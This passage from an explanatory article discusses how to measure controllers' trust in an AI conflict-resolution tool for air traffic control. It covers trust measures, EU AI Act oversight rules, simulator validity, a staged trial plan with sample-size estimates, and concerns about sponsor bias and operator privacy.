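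A single combined score is convenient for software that has to decide quickly when a controller needs help, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to adopt a tool, because gains on some measures can hide a loss on another. Suppose a controller's mental state, her trust and the safety of her traffic are each scored out of 100, and the scores change from 60, 60 and 90 to 80, 85 and 60 when she starts using a tool. She is more relaxed and more trusting, but her traffic is much less safe. A trial ought to detect this combination, yet a simple average of the three scores rises from 70 to 75.

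### Which measures suit operational use?

Measures that work in a laboratory may be impractical in a cockpit. Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, searched ten years of research for measures that could work in military aviation. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated whether the measures were suitable. The review recommended 28 measures, recommended another 23 with caution and rejected six.

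According to the later report on US Army aviators by Ranes and colleagues, the review found that behavioural measures best met both criteria. It also found some questionnaires useful before or immediately after a flight, and rated the Jian scale and a questionnaire on people's general tendency to trust technology highest. Some bodily signals were suitable too, but the team left them out of the aviator study because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

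The five recommended behaviours were compliance, delegation, intervention, reliance and response time. A log of these behaviours is not enough. Under the review's definitions, an operator who takes over from the automation is intervening even if the automation was right, and one who leaves it alone is relying on it even if it was wrong.

A measure can also be rated highly without predicting behaviour, as the aviators' questionnaires showed. The review calls for tests of its measures in operational settings.

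### Do authorities require anyone to measure trust?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 14 does not specify how to test for this bias or require anyone to measure trust. A provider might try to comply with a warning and some training, but the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their training.

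The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, but not air traffic control, which has its own safety law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI in aviation, so Article 14 may affect a conflict tool indirectly. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so a grid operator needs to check which date is in force.

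The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that includes human-factors objectives, such as making a system's output understandable to its users. The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team, and Viebahn and colleagues place GridOptions in the first group. EASA's guidance is not law, and EUROCONTROL issued the trust index that Goillau and colleagues developed for it only as a guideline. SafeTeam, an EU aviation project, warns that without usable evaluation frameworks, designers and regulators may struggle to tell whether digital assistants support their users.

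In the United States, nuclear regulations require "state-of-the-art" human-factors programmes for control rooms. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes Nuclear Regulatory Commission research that measured trust, but the report carries a notice that it is not regulatory guidance. People worked in a simulated reactor control room with automation that either waited for their consent or went ahead unless they objected. The more independent version did not consistently reduce workload, and sometimes increased it, particularly in simpler tasks. Trust ratings did not differ significantly overall.

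None of these documents makes a trust score a legal condition for using a system. They mainly address whether people can oversee the system and work safely with it. That seems the right priority for a trial too, with trust measured only to explain the results.

### Can a simulator mislead?

Most trials depend on simulators, and people may trust a simulated system for different reasons from a real one. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, gave 28 people the same security job on a university campus. Half walked between real buildings, and half moved through a copy of them on a screen. Robots patrolled two server rooms and sent an alert when they detected an intruder. Participants had to protect the servers from intruders and keep the servers from overheating.

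Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but interviews revealed a difference. People in the real buildings tended to check for themselves, and one compared the robots to "glorified security cameras". People in the virtual version judged the robots by whether their alerts had been accurate, and more often described them as assistants. The group in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, where they could watch the video, while the virtual group patrolled more.

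Workload also differed in the last trial. People in the real buildings had a higher overall workload score (70 out of 100, compared with 58), largely because they had to walk, but people in the virtual version reported more mental demand. A researcher with only the virtual results would have underestimated the overall workload and overestimated the mental demand.

With 14 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. The similar ratings are therefore weak evidence that trust was the same. The interview evidence is also weakened because the researchers who analysed it knew which group each person was in. Controllers also sit at a screen in the simulator and at work, so the gap may be smaller for them. Even so, Dallas and colleagues give a good reason to record what controllers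 check in a simulator and again with real traffic.

### A trial in five stages

Suppose an air traffic organisation wants to introduce the tool that suggests how to resolve conflicts. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that organisations should introduce such tools gradually, and hold back more advanced ways of sharing work until the current version has proved reliable, robust and explainable. The plan below applies this idea to a trial.

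| Stage | Main measure | Comparison | Result that would stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Instructors' verdicts on the safety of each solution | Controllers' solutions to the same conflicts, with the source hidden | The tool repeats a type of unsafe suggestion |
| Simulator | Share of conflicts that end safely when the tool is wrong | The same controllers on matched conflicts without the tool | The increase in unsafe endings could exceed a limit set in advance |
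| Shadow mode | Errors on live traffic, counted separately for each type of condition | Errors in the simulator under similar conditions | Errors are more common, or of a type that controllers have not practised catching |
| Limited use | Checks on suggestions where the tool is known to be weak | The same controllers' checks in the simulator | A controller accepts a wrong suggestion that her screen could have exposed |
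| Continued monitoring | Share of wrong suggestions caught | Results from the simulator and limited use | Controllers catch fewer errors, or get worse at resolving conflicts by themselves |

To measure trust, the researchers also ask each controller at every stage whether she would work live traffic with the tool and how many of its next 100 suggestions she expects to be right. They compare her estimate with the tool's record. Neither answer can qualify the tool for the next stage, because controllers might like a tool that makes them less safe. If the tool is good and controllers doubt it, the researchers look for the reason before anyone tries to persuade them.

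In the watching stage, instructors see replays that stop at each suggested solution. Some solutions come from controllers and some from the tool. This stage takes little effort, and a tool that fails it should go back to its developers before it takes up more of the controllers' time.

The simulator stage matters most, because it is the only one in which researchers can safely plant a wrong suggestion. The same controllers can also handle conflicts without the tool for comparison, since doing so teaches them nothing about its errors.

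The number of controllers depends on how much harm the organisation is prepared to overlook. If each controller faces one wrong suggestion and one matched conflict without the tool, a rough formula is

controllers needed ≈ 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / limit²

where *p* is the share of conflicts that end safely and the limit is the largest acceptable increase in unsafe endings. The 7.84 gives a harmless tool an 80% chance of passing, using a 95% interval. If *p* is 0.9, a limit of 20 percentage points requires about 35 controllers, and a limit of 10 points requires about 141.

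Few trials could recruit 141 controllers. The organisation should admit that a trial with 35 could miss a serious harm, and it should keep a second controller watching the traffic during limited use.

Simulations also need to measure workload at neighbouring positions. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation of automated train driving in which workload rose for the people managing traffic. The information from the automated trains did not fit their existing traffic management system and procedures. If the conflict tool overloads the planning controller in the same way, its developers should fix the problem before taking the tool any further.

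The simulator results apply only to the errors that researchers planted. Running the tool in shadow mode on live traffic may reveal others. If the tool misjudges aircraft that are avoiding storms, and controllers have practised only with errors about slow climbs, nobody knows whether they would catch the new error. The trial should then return to the simulator to test controllers on traffic that is avoiding storms.

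**Limited use.** Controllers now act on the tool's suggestions in one sector, at first in quiet hours. The researchers randomly choose which days have the tool, so that they can compare workload on similar shifts. They record which information controllers open before accepting a suggestion, and interview them about cases where they did not check. Volunteers probably trust the tool more than their colleagues do, so the trial should include some controllers who are sceptical of it. Researchers can learn little about the evening rush from quiet hours, so the rush needs its own period of limited use.

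If a controller accepts even one wrong suggestion while a warning is clearly visible, that is enough reason to pause this stage. It may be a slip that any controller could make, but the organisation should find out whether it was before the tool handles more traffic.

Monitoring continues after the trial ends because trust may keep changing for years. Reviewers check a sample of accepted suggestions, mostly from the conditions in which the tool is weak, and controllers have regular simulator sessions with and without the tool. A software update can change which errors the tool makes, so the tool should go back to an earlier stage after a major update. It should also go back if it is changed to act unless the controller objects, because controllers would then be doing a different job from the one in the trial.

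### Who runs the trial, and who sees the data?

An organisation that has paid for a tool usually wants its staff to accept it. AI4REALNET, for example, develops techniques to improve "human acceptance" as well as safety. If a sponsor treats acceptance as success, a rise in trust will seem like an improvement even when controllers are checking the tool's output too little.

Two of the five people who evaluated GridOptions worked for TenneT, and Viebahn was also the lead author of the paper that introduced the tool. This doesn't make their results wrong, and people who know a tool well can design better tasks for it, but the tasks they chose included no poor advice. An outside team should set the stopping rules for the conflict tool, plant the errors and publish the results whatever they are. The developers can help design the scenarios but shouldn't decide which ones count.

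Controllers have more to lose from a trial than its sponsor does, because a manager might see a controller who rejects many suggestions as obstructive, or one who accepts a planted error as incompetent. Controllers who expect this will change their answers and behaviour, so the results will be misleading as well as unfair to them.

Operators can sometimes be identified even when their names are removed. Viebahn and colleagues reported task results separately for operators numbered 1 to 8, and two of them had needed help more often than the others. In a group of eight, coworkers may be able to guess who those two were. The outside team should keep the individual records to itself and give managers only group results, from groups large enough that no one can be identified.

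Bodily signals need stricter limits. A module from AI4REALNET estimates an operator's stress and mental performance in real time from the heart's electrical activity, without asking the operator anything. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If stress counts as an emotion, whoever runs the control room would have to show that they needed the data for safety, and using it to appraise staff would be hard to justify. Before the trial starts, operators and their unions should have a written agreement on how the recordings may be used and when the researchers will delete them.
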